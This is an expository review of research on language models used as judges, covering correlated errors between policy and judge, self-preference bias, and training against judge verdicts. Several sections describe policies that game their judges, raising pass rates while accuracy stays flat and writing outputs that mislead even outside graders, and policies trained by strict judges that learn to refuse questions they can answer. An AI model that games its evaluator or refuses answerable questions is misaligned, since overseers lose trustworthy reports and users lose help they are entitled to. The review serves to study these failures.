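Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example where policy and judge each solve 70% of problems, using the judge raises precision by 28 points if their errors are independent (from 70% to 98%), by 14 points if they share errors, and not at all if the judge always agrees with the policy.

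The gain is meant to predict how much a policy would improve if it kept producing answers until the judge accepted one. Lu and colleagues tested this prediction on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predictions tracked the real improvements, and were better with ten attempts than with three. Lu and colleagues treat the gain as an upper limit. One reason it can be too high is that easy problems supply most of the accepted answers and so dominate the precision, whereas a user who resamples needs answers to the hard problems too.

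Lu and colleagues then compared judges grading their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. Among the 21 post-trained models, judges gained least on their own answers, somewhat more within the family, and most across families. As judges got better at solving problems, they marked as correct a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Better solvers were therefore more useful for checking other families' answers, but not for checking their own.

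Part of this could arise without any bias towards relatives. The gain can't exceed the policy's error rate, so a strong model that grades itself has little room to improve. Its remaining errors are also on problems that are hard for it. When the same model grades other families, it can catch the mistakes that weaker policies make on easy problems. This affects the comparison within and across families less, because each family in the test includes small models.

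The families also overlap. Lu and colleagues count base and post-trained versions of the same models as separate families. Their "DeepSeek" family consists of Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, so a Qwen judge grading them counts as judging a different family. If a common base causes shared errors, this overlap would make the measured difference between families too small.

Measuring similarity directly avoids some of these problems with labels. For 12 of the models, Lu and colleagues turned each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close two models' solutions were on average. Judges falsely accepted more answers from policies whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. The gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but within families it was too small to show a clear pattern. A second measure, based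 on how predictable the policy's text was to the judge, showed the same overall pattern.

However, solutions can be similar because they share a mistake or because they share a writing style. Lu and colleagues did not count how many of the falsely accepted answers matched the judge's own answer. Their results fit a judge that re-solves the problem and makes the same errors, but they would also fit a judge that favors a familiar style of argument.

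### Reasoning models that have already checked

Post-training raised the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by an average of 8.2 points over their base versions, and that of the Qwen3 models by 35.4. In both families, it also made judges accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-checking. Qwen3 judges also got worse at checking other models in their family. But both families got better at checking models from other families, especially Qwen3.

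Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking is weak because strong reasoning models often check their work while they solve a problem, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. This explanation does not depend on favouritism. To test it, they searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek families also gained least from grading themselves.

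This explanation is plausible, but with only four families, many other differences could produce the same pattern. A model can also write "wait" without checking anything. The explanation is also partly compatible with shared errors, because a model's checks on its own work, like a vote over repeated runs, may not remove the mistakes it makes most consistently.

Grading Qwen3 with an equally strong model from another family would help to separate the two explanations. If Qwen3's own checks have already caught everything a second check could find, the outside judge should also gain little. If the outside judge gains much more than Qwen3 does, Qwen3 was missing errors because it shared them. The averages Lu and colleagues report for each judge combine strong and weak policies, so they don't show which explanation is right.

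All these judges were general models prompted to act as a teacher and evaluate a student's answer step by step. The prompt did not include an instruction to solve the problem first. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models can reason at length, but Lu and colleagues did not train any of the judges to judge. Judges trained on an answer key might pass fewer wrong answers from models in their own family.

### Sudoku and facts

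Whether a judge inevitably shares the policy's errors depends on the task. Judges gained most on Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics benchmarks, and less on common sense, science and general knowledge.

A 3SAT puzzle gives a list of clauses and asks for true or false values that satisfy them all. One that Lu and colleagues print has four variables and six clauses, such as "not *c*, or not *b*, or *d*". Because *d* appears in every clause, any answer that makes *d* true is right, whatever the values of *a*, *b* and *c*. That gives eight right answers, and a judge that worked out one of them and compared would reject the other seven. If the judge instead checks the answer against the six clauses, it gets the verdict right every time and doesn't need its own solution, which could contain the same mistake as the answer it is grading.

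To check a fact, such as the year a treaty was signed, a judge must have learned it correctly. If it learned the wrong year from the same text as the policy, it will mark the policy's wrong answer as correct. The obvious way to check a matrix product also requires the judge to work out the answer itself, but mistakes in multiplication are more likely to be slips, which a second computation often catches.

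The mathematics benchmarks fall in between. A judge can check some answers by substituting them into an equation, but the problem about Oliver's kiwis gives no such equation.

### How much another family helps

A newer study is less encouraging about switching families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 open models from five families the same true and false claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both do so is

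$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1 - p_1)\,p_2(1 - p_2)}$$

Gorbett and colleagues compared families using probes rather than written verdicts. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 for within-family pairs to 0.26 for cross-family pairs, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This rise was at least partly due to less accurate models among the cross-family pairs, and it disappeared when those models were left out.

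The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 4% of them. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. So a more accurate judge from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from outside it.

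Gorbett and colleagues' result is compatible with Lu and colleagues' because the tasks differ. With true-or-false claims, two wrong verdicts always match, so *m* is 1 and a judge from another family can help only by erring on different claims. With open answers, it can also help by making different mistakes on the same problem. Each model in the newer study also judged a fixed claim by itself, so it could not be persuaded by a solution that resembled its own. In some training experiments, described in the next section, a judge from another family was also no safer than one from the same family.

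Individual pairs varied much more than the averages. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a crude basis for choosing a judge. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from how models write. They collected 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compressed together than apart, since text that shares patterns compresses well together. They allowed for length and the mix of characters. Pairs with less in common gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten unrelated benchmarks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22, but the method needs no answer key and may help in choosing panels of judges.

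### Self-preference

Judges sometimes favour their own answers even when those answers are no better. Researchers call this self-preference, and it overlaps with shared error but is not the same. A judge that re-solves the problem will tend to prefer its own answer because it reaches the same conclusion again. But a judge may also favour its own phrasing, which can determine which of two correct answers it chooses.

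Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score all the answers, then kept pairs whose scores were nearly equal. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. Each model then chose between its own answer and another model's, shown in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model picked its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

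Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, favoured its own answers most, choosing them in 74% of cases, against 43% in the comparison without its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most, with figures of 19% and 42%. The quality of a model's answers had no clear relationship to how fairly it judged.

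Reasoning models showed no common pattern. The thinking version of Qwen3 favoured itself slightly more than the ordinary version did, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking favoured others, though both did little better than chance even on pairs with a large difference in quality. The judges had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out a solution before choosing. Because the answers were of equal quality, the experiment gives little evidence of how often a judge accepts a wrong one.

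Results were more uniform when *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, rank one another's answers to medical questions and their own. Every judge favoured itself, placing its own answer 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. This held even for judges whose answers the others ranked near the bottom. Knowing which model had written an answer did not explain the bias. Re-solving could explain it, because a judge that reaches the same medical conclusion twice can prefer its own answer without recognising its own writing.

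A judge's preference for its own output can extend to the output of other models in its family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that grade text about images and found signs of favouritism in nine of twelve pairings of different models built on Qwen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a model's preference for itself from a preference for its family.

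A judge may pass a wrong answer because the wording is familiar or because it makes the same mistake when it solves the problem. To tell which, researchers could have an unrelated model reword wrong answers that the judge passed, without changing the result. If the judge then rejects them, it had passed them because of their wording. If it still passes them and its own solution contains the same mistake, rewording will not help it catch the error.

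## What a policy learns from a judge's errors

A false acceptance rate measured before training applies to the answers the policy writes at that point, and training on the judge's verdicts changes those answers. Suppose a policy writes 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and the judge passes every right answer and 10 of the wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 25%. Training discourages only the 30 rejected answers and favours any replacement that passes. If half of them are replaced by right answers and half by wrong answers that the judge passes, the policy ends up with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and all 100 pass. The false acceptance rate has risen from 25% to 100% without any change in the judge, and the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, which was 4, is now 1.

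The policy did improve in this example. If it had replaced all 30 rejected answers with wrong ones that pass, it would have reached the same pass rate with its accuracy still at 60%. A wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a right answer, so the outcome depends on which kind the policy produces more readily.

When the judge re-solves the problem, training can push a policy away from answers it already gets right. Suppose a policy answers the problem about Oliver's kiwis eight times, five times with 190 and three times with 185, and the judge wrongly subtracts the small kiwis and gets 185. Each 185 then earns 1 and each 190 earns 0. Subtracting the average reward and dividing by the spread, as is usual, gives the wrong answers an advantage of about +1.3 and the right ones about −0.8. Taken to its limit, this training would produce a policy that gives the judge's own solution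 to every problem. If the judge solves 70% of the problems, all of the policy's answers would pass but only 70% would be correct.

A policy that never writes 185 cannot learn it from this reward. The danger is probably greater when the policy and judge share a base model, because the policy is then more likely to make the judge's mistakes.

### Pass rates that rise without accuracy

Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade its own answers to school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. On 1,319 problems kept out of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy, measured against a key withheld from the judge, went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

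Accuracy was this low because Zhou suppressed the policy's visible reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and asking for a reply in a short fixed format. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, which was 79% at the start, so a large gap was possible. When Qwen3 policies could reason at length, they solved 76% to 88% of the problems before training, and the gap afterwards was 9 to 13 points. The large gap therefore doesn't predict well what would happen on school mathematics under normal conditions. It is more informative about problems near the limit of a policy's ability.

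A control run shows that the verdicts caused the inflation. Zhou kept the training method and the data but rewarded answers that matched the key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. With the judge's verdict as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. However, when Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose in only three of five runs, by 16 to 21 points.

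Judges not involved in the Qwen policy's training also accepted more of its wrong answers afterward. The figures below come from the run in which this effect was smallest. The last column gives the rise as a share of the largest rise possible, so a judge that went from accepting 50% of wrong answers to accepting 75% would score 50%.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | After (%) | Share of remaining room (%) |
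|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, used in training | 65 | 91 | 73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59 | 83 | 60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57 | 77 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 | 65 |

A larger model from the policy's own family resisted only partly. Family did not consistently predict how much a judge changed, since Llama changed least but Gemma changed more than either of the larger Qwen models. Zhou also trained a Qwen policy against the Llama judge, which reduced the problem but did not solve it. The pass rate ended 40 points above accuracy, compared with 61 points when the policy judged itself.

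Requiring several judges to agree did not solve the problem either. A panel that passed an answer only if the 4B Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers in the table's run. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the panel's false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%. The 14B Qwen judge, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

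Most of these acceptances are not shared errors, although Zhou calls this a shared blind spot. The 4B judge solves 93% of these problems on its own, so it was passing answers that it could have shown to be wrong.

### Better judges and other families

Wang used separate models for the policy and the judge. He trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the same kind of school problems. The four main judges were three Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model. Wang later added three more judges from the Llama and OLMo families, and one Qwen3 judge smaller than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. All the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning.

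Average accuracy on 200 new problems never rose by more than 4 points in any of the twelve combinations of policy and judge, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded it. With the 3B Qwen judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

A control here also used the answer key as the reward. It raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy could have learned something from a better reward. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may have failed to improve under the judges more because training was short than because of their verdicts. Short training does not explain its steep falls under weak judges, because its accuracy did not fall when the answer key was the reward.

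To measure how deeply a policy had exploited a judge, Wang used the same share of remaining room as in the last column above, averaged over steps 101 to 150. He compared it with the judge's quality before training, measured by AUC. This is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. These are the results for the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy:

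| Judge | AUC before training | Depth (%) | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 98 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 82 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 37 | 33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 83 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 67 | 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 99 | 2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 85 | 21 |

Depth tended to be lower with better judges (rank correlation −0.69 over the twelve combinations), and within each family the larger judge held up better. A bigger lead over the policy did not always make a judge safer. The 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the smaller policy than the 7B judge was of the larger one, but the smaller policy got 30% of the way to full acceptance 2.6 times sooner. Twelve combinations are too few to say whether the judge's quality or its lead matters more in general.

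Llama judges were fooled at least as badly as Qwen judges of similar size, even though the policies were Qwen models. If sharing a family with the policy made judges easy to exploit, the Qwen judges should have done worse. Against the smaller policy, the two 3B judges were almost level, at 83% for Llama and 82% for Qwen. Against the larger policy, Llama did worse, at 80% compared with 65% for Qwen. For judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the figures were 67% for Llama and 37% for Qwen.

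But the Llama judges were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When compared at similar AUC instead of similar size, they did better than the Qwen judges. The 8B Llama and the 3B Qwen started with almost the same AUC, and the Llama ended 15 points less deeply fooled. So differences in quality may obscure a family effect. The OLMo judges do not fit that pattern, because they also come from outside the policy's family but did no better than Qwen judges of similar AUC. Here too, a judge's accuracy seems to matter more than its family.

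Wang also tested how well the errors transferred to a judge not used in training, the 3B Llama. Wrong answers from runs against the weakest Qwen judge had little effect on it. Wrong answers from runs against the 3B and 7B Qwen judges raised its acceptance rate by 7% to 36% of the amount it could still rise. Errors that a good judge misses may be the most worrying, because other judges miss some of them too.

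### Single answers and kinds of question

Both mathematics studies found that policies applied what they had learned to new problems. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined this transfer more closely. In 814 runs, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the policy on about 750 others.

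The graders included an answer key, a much stronger model, and five judges about the same size as the policies. Those five judges gave one-word verdicts without seeing a reference answer. Yue and Vance used the probability of "Yes" as the judge's confidence that the answer was right.

Policies learned to give wrong answers that their judge rewarded, but this mostly did not carry over to new questions. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Yue and Vance also built an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for a policy to learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

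Correct verdicts on single answers did not carry over much to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with a simple rule applied to the untrained policy, which was to sample 32 answers to each question and say "I don't know" where they agreed least. Policies trained with the answer key or the strongest judge were about as good as this rule at choosing which questions to answer. The graders' knowledge led to roughly one extra corrected answer per hundred new questions.

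Patterns that a policy can recognise in a question or an answer do carry over to new questions. In all eight runs, policies trained with a grader that rewarded long wrong answers gave longer answers to new ones. For wrong answers that every judge accepted, 26% of the training effect carried over, compared with 9% for those that only one judge accepted. Yue and Vance attribute half to two thirds of the carry-over from these shared errors to the form of the answer and the kind of question. A policy is therefore more likely to generalise an error that many judges share.

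This may explain why the mathematics results look so different. A policy can apply a way of writing solutions to any problem, whereas a wrong capital applies to only one country. The training method also matters. Yue and Vance penalised policies for drifting from the original model, and Wang did not. When Yue and Vance removed the penalty, two Llama runs with a lenient judge answered 39% of new questions correctly by the end of training, compared with 75% for the untrained model. Wrong answers may therefore not stay local under every training method.

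### Twelve verdicts about former states

The most damaging error in these experiments was a false rejection. At the ordinary threshold, the judge built on Qwen3.5 accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the answers, and the Qwen judge accepted an answer from Llama only if it gave that answer more than a 98% probability of being correct. It rejected "Rome", the correct answer for the capital of the Roman Republic, because it gave that answer a probability of 96%.

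The judge doubted the capitals of former states in general. To test how this affected the policies, Yue and Vance wrote a test with 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187, including the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, but for only 1% of the present-day states.

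The training set had asked for the capital of a former state just 17 times. Llama had answered twelve of these questions correctly, and the judge had rejected eleven of the twelve answers. To check that so few verdicts could have this effect, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve known answers. These are the shares of known former-state capitals that the policies then refused to give:

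| Right answers rejected, of twelve | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 | 85 | 41 |
| 8 | 91 | 81 |
| 12 | 97 | 76 |

Each figure is the average of two runs, which can differ widely. When none of the twelve were rejected, one Llama run refused 9% and the other 54%. Even so, every run with all twelve rejected lost more of the capitals than any run with none rejected.

The policies also went further than their judges, turning a difference in how often the judge rejected answers into something close to a rule about when to refuse. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, depending on the judge, and very few of the present-day capitals that its judge would have rejected. Training had not removed the knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama trained with the Qwen judge gave the right capital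 for about 94% of those it had refused.

A developer watching the usual metrics would probably miss this. Llama knew only 11 former-state capitals among the 750 ordinary test questions, so losing every one would lower its accuracy by about 1.5 points. The overall abstention rate, or how often a policy says "I don't know", is no more informative, because a strict judge mostly changes which questions a policy refuses. At the strictest setting, policies refused 25.5 questions they knew the answer to per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained on random rejections at the same abstention rate.

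The loss can also happen with a lenient grader. Yue and Vance repeated the test with a grader that accepted as many answers as the key did. Rejecting the twelve answers instead of accepting them raised the share of questions about former-state capitals that Llama refused from 5% to 90%, while its overall abstention rate fell from 8% to 6%. They recommend that developers sort a judge's rejections by kind of question before training, and sort the policy's refusals the same way afterwards.

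The problem affected not only questions about the capitals of former states but also those asking which country a place is in. On new questions of this second kind, Llama policies trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of those they had previously answered confidently and correctly. Policies trained with similarly strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. Both categories consist of short factual questions, and Yue and Vance have not shown that whole categories disappear in the same way from open-ended writing.

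### Five judges, or the policy's own vote

The judges often rejected the same right answers. On one of the three question sets, when one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of all five judges separated right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did. But when Yue and Vance made the vote as strict as a single judge, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve known answers, depending on the policy. After training with this vote, the Qwen policy refused 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 95%. A looser vote would have rejected two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

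They had more success with a grader that used no judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. If not, only "I don't know" earned a reward. In effect, the policy was graded against its own repeated answers, so it shared all of the grader's consistent errors.

Policies trained with such a grader scored only 0.2 points out of 100 below those trained with the real answer key, averaged over both policies and all three question sets, even though the reasoning about repeated runs implies that the grader should be nearly useless for catching mistakes. The policies trained with it refused to name 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known.

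This is less surprising because the policy mainly learns when to say "I don't know", and agreement among its own samples is a good guide to that. The answer key's extra information would help most on questions where the policy is confidently wrong, but corrections of that kind barely carried over to new questions.

The exception was the Qwen policy on TriviaQA, where the vote scored 3.4 points below the key. The policy was overconfident on these questions. Its answers were right half the time only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed, so requiring only 20 to agree rewarded many wrong answers. A cutoff of 27 closed the gap, but a developer needs some questions with known answers to find the right cutoff.

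### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got what looks like a much better result with reasoning judges. Their standard of quality was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, which scored answers to ordinary user requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict these scores. Some judges learned to give only the score. Others first learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning, and then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to its own.

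Three policies then trained against these judges, and almost all eventually earned nearly full marks from the judge training them. With the non-reasoning judges, the large model's scores for the same policies eventually fell, though larger judges delayed the fall. With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the large model's scores kept rising, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

This result is weak evidence that reasoning protects a judge, because when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had earned their high scores with outputs that misled the judges, not with better work. These outputs also misled the large model and GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which had no part in training the judges. The study is good evidence that the two kinds of judge lead to different scores, but not that reasoning judges lead to better answers.

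The reasoning judges had also learned by imitating the large model that measured the results. To test how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues trained some reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without the imitation stage. Policies trained with these judges failed much as they had with non-reasoning judges, even when the judge predicted the large model's scores as well as one trained with imitation. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, an 8B judge without imitation reached 86.0 and a 4B judge with it reached 85.9, but only the 4B judge led to policies that the large model rated highly.

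Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from learning how a better judge reasons. But the small judges may also have picked up the large model's weaknesses by imitating it, so that the same things misled both. In that case, shared errors affected the measurement, and an independent examiner might have reported a decline in both groups.

### Training against a judge that re-solves

Of these four studies, only Zhou's tests re-solving. The judges in Wang's study and in Yue and Vance's study had no room to write a solution. The judges in Liu and colleagues' study could reason, but their prompt did not ask them to write their own solution, and many of the requests had no single right answer.

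Re-solving would probably have prevented many of the false rejections that Yue and Vance found. When they gave the strict Qwen judge trivia questions directly, it correctly answered 81% of those on which it had rejected a right answer from the Qwen policy, and 67% of those on which it had rejected one from the Llama policy. If it had compared the policies' answers with its own on the questions it got right, it would have accepted them.

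Zhou found that the 4B judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers that self-training had produced when it was told to solve the problem itself but could see the policy's answer. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, although the policy's answer was still in the prompt. With the policy's answer hidden, the judge accepted about the same share of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

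Zhou also trained a policy using verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The training no longer rewarded errors, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The policy and the judge came from the same model here, but they worked under very different conditions, so the result does not show that a common base is harmless. The judge could reason and solved 93% of the problems, while the policy had to answer without visible reasoning and got about 20% right. Most of the policy's errors were therefore ones the judge did not make. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the result. If the policy had been free to reason and had failed only where the judge also fails, it might have learned the judge's mistakes from the same reward.

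The judge's accuracy limits how many wrong answers it can accept. A pure re-solver accepts a wrong answer only when it gets the problem wrong itself, so accepted wrong answers can make up at most 7% of all answers if it solves 93% of the problems, or 30% if it solves 70%. The false acceptance rate has no such fixed limit, because it is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. As training removes the errors that the judge catches, more and more of the policy's remaining errors will be ones it shares with the judge.

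Zhou also ran a harder test on programming problems, though without any training. A judge picked the best of 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou compared how often the judge called its choice correct with how often that program worked. For an 8B Qwen judge, the difference was 38 percentage points. It fell to 23 when the judge had to commit to its own solution first, and a 14B judge did no better. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first raised the difference from 59 points to 64.

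## What the written reasons add to the verdict

A judge that writes down its own solution before grading leaves more than a verdict behind. A reader who already knows the verdict can go on to read the solution and the comparison, but may not learn anything from them. For an accepted answer, the evidence in the text is

$$L_T = \frac{P(T \mid \text{accepted and right})}{P(T \mid \text{accepted and wrong})}$$

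where *T* stands for everything the reader can make out in the rationale. The reader multiplies the odds after the acceptance by $L_T$, so a value of 1 means that the rationale added nothing to the verdict.

The contents of *T* depend on the reader. A reader who can follow the derivation may notice an invalid step, while one who can't sees a fluent text, free of obvious contradictions, that ends in the policy's answer. A judge can write such a text whether the answer is right or wrong. In the earlier example with shared errors, the judge passes 580 right answers and 108 wrong ones. If 90% of the rationales in each group read well and the reader keeps only those, 522 right answers and 97 wrong ones remain, so the share of right answers stays at 84%.

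Re-solving probably pushes $L_T$ even closer to 1 for such a reader. A random slip in the judge's working might leave a visible contradiction, but it seldom produces the policy's exact wrong answer, so the judge usually rejects that answer. When a wrong answer passes, it is more often because judge and policy misread the problem in the same way, and the working that follows a misreading can be flawless, as with Oliver's kiwis.

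*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a rationale that clearly supports its verdict is little evidence that the verdict is right. Twelve general-purpose models compared pairs of answers to everyday requests and gave reasons, and human annotators compared the same pairs. The researchers then read 390 of the models' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the requests or the answers, and tried to tell which verdict each rationale supported. They identified the model's verdict from 84.7% of the rationales when it agreed with the human annotator's and from 86.6% when it didn't.

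"Wrong" here means only that the judge disagreed with one person's preference, often on a matter of taste such as which answer sounds more natural. Most of the requests had no single answer to work out. But the readers had only the text, much like someone who can't check a derivation.

A reader with an independent view of the question is better off. Mikhailov and colleagues also used a small language model to estimate how much of the human annotator's written reasoning each judge's reasons covered. The average score was 36 to 39 out of 100 for right verdicts and 21 to 23 for wrong ones. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because an annotator who preferred the other answer was arguing for a different conclusion.

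### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson who can't assess a question should respond when a second expert agrees with the first. Let *H* be the claim, *X* the event that the first expert believes it, and *Y* the event that the second one does. The evidence from both together is

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

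The last factor is the second expert's contribution. If the first expert is the policy and the second is the judge, this factor is the likelihood ratio of an acceptance.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the last factor is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is. The same is true of a follower who accepts only 40% of the guru's claims, if that rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

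A second expert's agreement counts as evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may reach the belief separately, like another eyewitness to the same event, or may listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections and find none that hold. A judge that re-solves the problem is like the other eyewitness, and a judge that checks the policy's steps is like the expert who looks for objections.

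Working separately isn't enough if something else misleads both the policy and the judge. John Pollock, a philosopher, suggested treating experts as independent unless there is evidence against it. Goldman, another philosopher, replied that two people in one field may never have influenced each other, but it is extremely common for a third expert to have influenced both. For a policy and a judge, that common influence is a shared base model.

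*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The dispute matters less for AI judges than for people, because a developer can test a judge on questions with known answers and measure how often it passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

A rationale comes from the same judge as the verdict, so it isn't independent evidence that the verdict is right. A sentence such as "I solved this separately and also got 185" repeats what a reader could infer from the acceptance. Collecting rationales from several judges has the same weakness if their errors coincide. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, when one of the five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on 69% of the same comparisons, against 38% overall. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five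 agreed on a verdict that the human annotator had rejected, and a reader could have had five coherent rationales supporting it.

### What a reader gains by checking

Goldman also distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can persuade a layperson for good reason. In the direct way, the listener sees that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. In the indirect way, the listener can't judge the premises but infers that the expert knows the subject from how they argue, for instance by rebutting every objection. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are poor signs of knowledge, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have them too. Language models write smoothly about nearly everything, so the indirect way gives readers little reason to trust an AI judge's rationale.

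Written reasons help most when the reader can check them directly. A forum post, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, illustrates this with a wet pavement. If sprinklers tend to run at night, knowing the hour helps a person guess whether the pavement is slippery, but once they know the sprinkler is on, the hour adds nothing. In the same way, once a reader has verified a derivation, it no longer matters that the judge who wrote it shares a base model with the policy. Shared errors are a problem only for claims the reader accepts without checking.

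Suppose a reader checks the 688 accepted answers in the example and catches the mistake in half of the 108 wrong ones, without flagging any right ones. That leaves 580 right answers and 54 wrong ones, which raises the share of right answers from 84% to 91%. For the answers that pass this check, $L_T$ is 2. The reader has to study all 688 solutions, and might share some of the mistakes, since people misread problems too.

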